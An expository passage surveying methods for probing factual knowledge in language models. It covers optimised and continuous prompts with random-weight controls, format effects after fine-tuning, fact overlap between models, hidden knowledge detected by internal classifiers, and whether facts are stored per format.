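The controls for a trained prompt are networks with random weights, relations with evenly distributed answers, and invented names. If they don't explain a relation's score, the model most likely encodes some of the facts that the prompt elicits. It may still be unable to recall them when a person asks. If ten ordinary wordings fail and a trained prompt succeeds on facts that are hard to guess, the model has probably encoded those facts but can't easily recall them.

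### A wrong answer to an optimised prompt

A wrong answer to an optimised prompt may mean only that the search failed to find a good prompt, or that the prompt favours a common answer too strongly. On the "capital of" relation, for example, OptiPrompt did worse than the handwritten template.

Training from several random starts helps detect an unlucky search. The experimenter should also keep the untrained template as a candidate and choose between it and the trained prompts by testing them on facts not used in training. For "capital of", this test would probably have selected the template. But none of these steps can show that no better prompt exists.

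A more informative control is to add invented facts to a model's training text, confirm that the model has learned them, and count how many a probe recovers. *From Storage to Access* (2026) cites experiments in which models couldn't produce facts known to come from such added text. If a trained prompt recovered 60% of the planted facts, its failure on another fact would be weak evidence that the fact was missing. The recovery rate would be only a rough estimate for other facts, because models may retrieve planted facts more or less easily than facts from ordinary pre-training.

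### A difference between two models

When one model scores higher than another on the same question, it may have encoded more facts, recall them better, or answer in the expected form more often. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions and then tested it on general trivia. The share of answers that exactly matched the recorded ones fell from 65% to 44%, but multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts hardly changed, so the drop may not reflect a large loss of knowledge.

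Among 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the retrained one hadn't, 77% of the retrained model's answers were too long or in the wrong format. With four solved examples added to the prompt, it answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Most of these failures therefore reflect how the retrained model answers, not which facts it has stored. A fair comparison should give both models examples of the expected format and grade the meaning of their answers.

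Wu, Khan and colleagues compared 49 models using the method described earlier, in which a list of solved examples replaces the question. Every model received the same kind of input and chose among 100 candidate answers, so answer length and format mattered much less. Chat versions of models nearly always scored below the originals. Chat training may make some facts harder to retrieve, or it may make models worse at continuing a bare list of names and dates.

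Two total scores also don't show whether the models know the same facts. Wu, Khan and colleagues therefore calculated an overlap, which they call the subsumption rate:

$$\eta = \frac{|K_{\text{small}} \cap K_{\text{large}}|}{|K_{\text{small}}|},$$

where K is the set of facts that a model gets right. For the smallest and largest Pythia models, they report 0.403 and conclude that the larger one knows less than half of what the smaller one knows. That is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. The larger model gets 64.8% of all facts right, so it would have to do much worse than usual on exactly the facts that the smaller model finds easy. The same oddity appears in all six model families in their comparison.

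The figures make more sense if the calculation divided by the number of facts the larger model gets right. The facts that both Pythia models get right would then be about 0.403 × 64.8% = 26% of all facts. The smaller model gets 33.4% right, so the larger one would retain roughly 78% of the facts the smaller one gets right. Either way, comparing the models fact by fact reveals losses that don't show up in the totals.

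If an experimenter optimises a separate prompt for each model, each model also needs its own random-weights control. We can be more confident in a ranking of the models if it also holds for several readable prompts, for facts that are hard to guess, and for more than one answer format.

### Hidden knowledge

A model may encode a fact that no tested prompt makes it say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts by comparing a model's outputs with its internal vectors. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q with a set A of right answers and a set W of plausible wrong ones, the score is

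$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,w)],$$

where S is some way of scoring an answer. It may use the probability of generating the answer, or the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked. Gekhman and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to judge answers from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier achieves a higher K than any score based on outputs, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

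For the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
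| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

"B58" is also a BMW engine, which probably explains why the model prefers "BMW". Under LAMA's method, this would count as a failure, although the classifier ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones.

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The classifier's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

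The classifier raises the same problem as an optimised prompt, because it too learned from example facts. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of its training data and chose four relations they considered hard to guess. But one of these was "manufacturer", which a classifier without any language model could often predict from product names in LAMA. In the Volvo example, a classifier that simply preferred answers appearing in the product's name would rank the answers perfectly. Training the same kind of classifier on the vectors of a network with random weights would help measure such shortcuts.

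Calderon and colleagues suggest instead that facts which seem accessible only through a model's internal vectors may just need a better context, such as the passage in which the model learned them. This remains possible because Gekhman's group used only one wording per question, due to the cost. Running both tests on the same facts could help settle this. If the Wikipedia passage elicited most of the facts that only the classifier had detected, then prompts could elicit those facts even though ordinary questions did not.

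### One stored fact or several?

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) question whether a model has one copy of each fact that different prompts reach more or less easily, as calling a fact "encoded" suggests. They tested 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. They used saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from different points in its training.

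If every format draws on the same stored fact, a model that can retrieve the fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it has already mastered. The seven-billion-parameter model failed to do so by the expected point in training in 47.9% of the testable cases, and the 32-billion-parameter model failed in 50.3%. Facts that first appeared in formats where the model had to produce the answer generally carried over to the others, but transfer in the other direction was less reliable.

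These delays don't prove that a model stores separate copies of a fact, because it might store the fact once and learn different ways to retrieve it. Elhelo and colleagues therefore searched for small groups of components that a model needs to recall one fact in one format. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a group cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

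This is strong evidence that the model uses some components for a particular fact in a particular format. But the search penalised any group of components whose removal affected other formats, so it could have missed a common store that feeds into the format-specific parts. Until researchers can distinguish these possibilities, it is safer to conclude that the model encodes the fact for sentence completion than that it has stored the fact for any use.

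### Which kind of probe should be the default?

Zhong and colleagues prefer continuous prompts to token strings found by search. They found that it is rarely clear why a string elicits a particular answer, even though readability is supposed to be its main advantage. If both kinds of prompt are opaque, they argue, researchers should use the kind that is easier to train and elicits more correct facts, including hard ones.

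Given this opacity, Youssef and colleagues instead want methods that produce prompts people can interpret, so that researchers can keep the gains from optimisation and have more reason to trust them. Optimised prompts may do better because they resemble the model's training text or because they encode the distribution of facts in the benchmark, and it is hard to tell which when the prompt is unreadable.

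Readable prompts can also hint at the answer. One of LPAQA's highest-ranked prompts for occupations is "[MASK] and actors [X]", which suggests a common answer. But a reader can notice the word "actors", remove it and test the prompt again. Readability makes some problems easier to find, but it doesn't replace controls.

Wu, Khan and colleagues prefer to avoid relation-specific wording entirely. They argue that free choice of prompts invites overfitting and "side-channels", their term for the hints in the wording described earlier. They instead use lists of subject–object pairs, which work on different models without new training. In the open-ended test reported earlier, their method beat human-written prompts by 16 points, but when models had to choose from 100 candidate answers, the lead shrank to 7 points (78% against 71%). More than half of the original advantage apparently came from showing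 models the expected form of the answer.

The rest may come more from having many examples than from leaving out the wording. For the relation "original broadcaster", Wu, Khan and colleagues put ordinary phrases between the subjects and objects in their lists, and accuracy changed little. But when they gave false birth years to 40 of 200 Nobel laureates in a list, the model assigned much lower probabilities to the correct years near them in the list. Replacing 40 laureates with invented people had little effect.

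Lists can still reveal which answers are common, so they also need a test with invented names. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it has found the matching pair, but this doesn't show that it can connect the relation with the word "capital", which an ordinary question would test.

The best probe depends on the claim being tested. To find out what people will get from a model, researchers should use ordinary questions in several wordings, because users don't write optimised prompts. To look for facts those questions miss, they can add passages, lists of examples and trained prompts, each with a control for guessing. They should start with the readable methods, which work on closed models and make it easier to spot when a prompt gives away information about the answer. Continuous prompts are most useful as a further check on an open model, when a few readable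 wordings have failed to elicit facts that are hard to guess.

All these probes test only the facts somebody chose to include. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead ask models to list everything they know about a subject. Their benchmark covers 10,000 Wikipedia topics and measures how many of a model's statements are supported by reference texts and how much of the reference information the model mentions. It also includes 100 things that don't exist, such as the "U-Bahn Dresden", about which a model should list nothing. The prompt still affects the result, since making models use a standard set of property names increased the share of supported statements but reduced the amount of reference information they mentioned.
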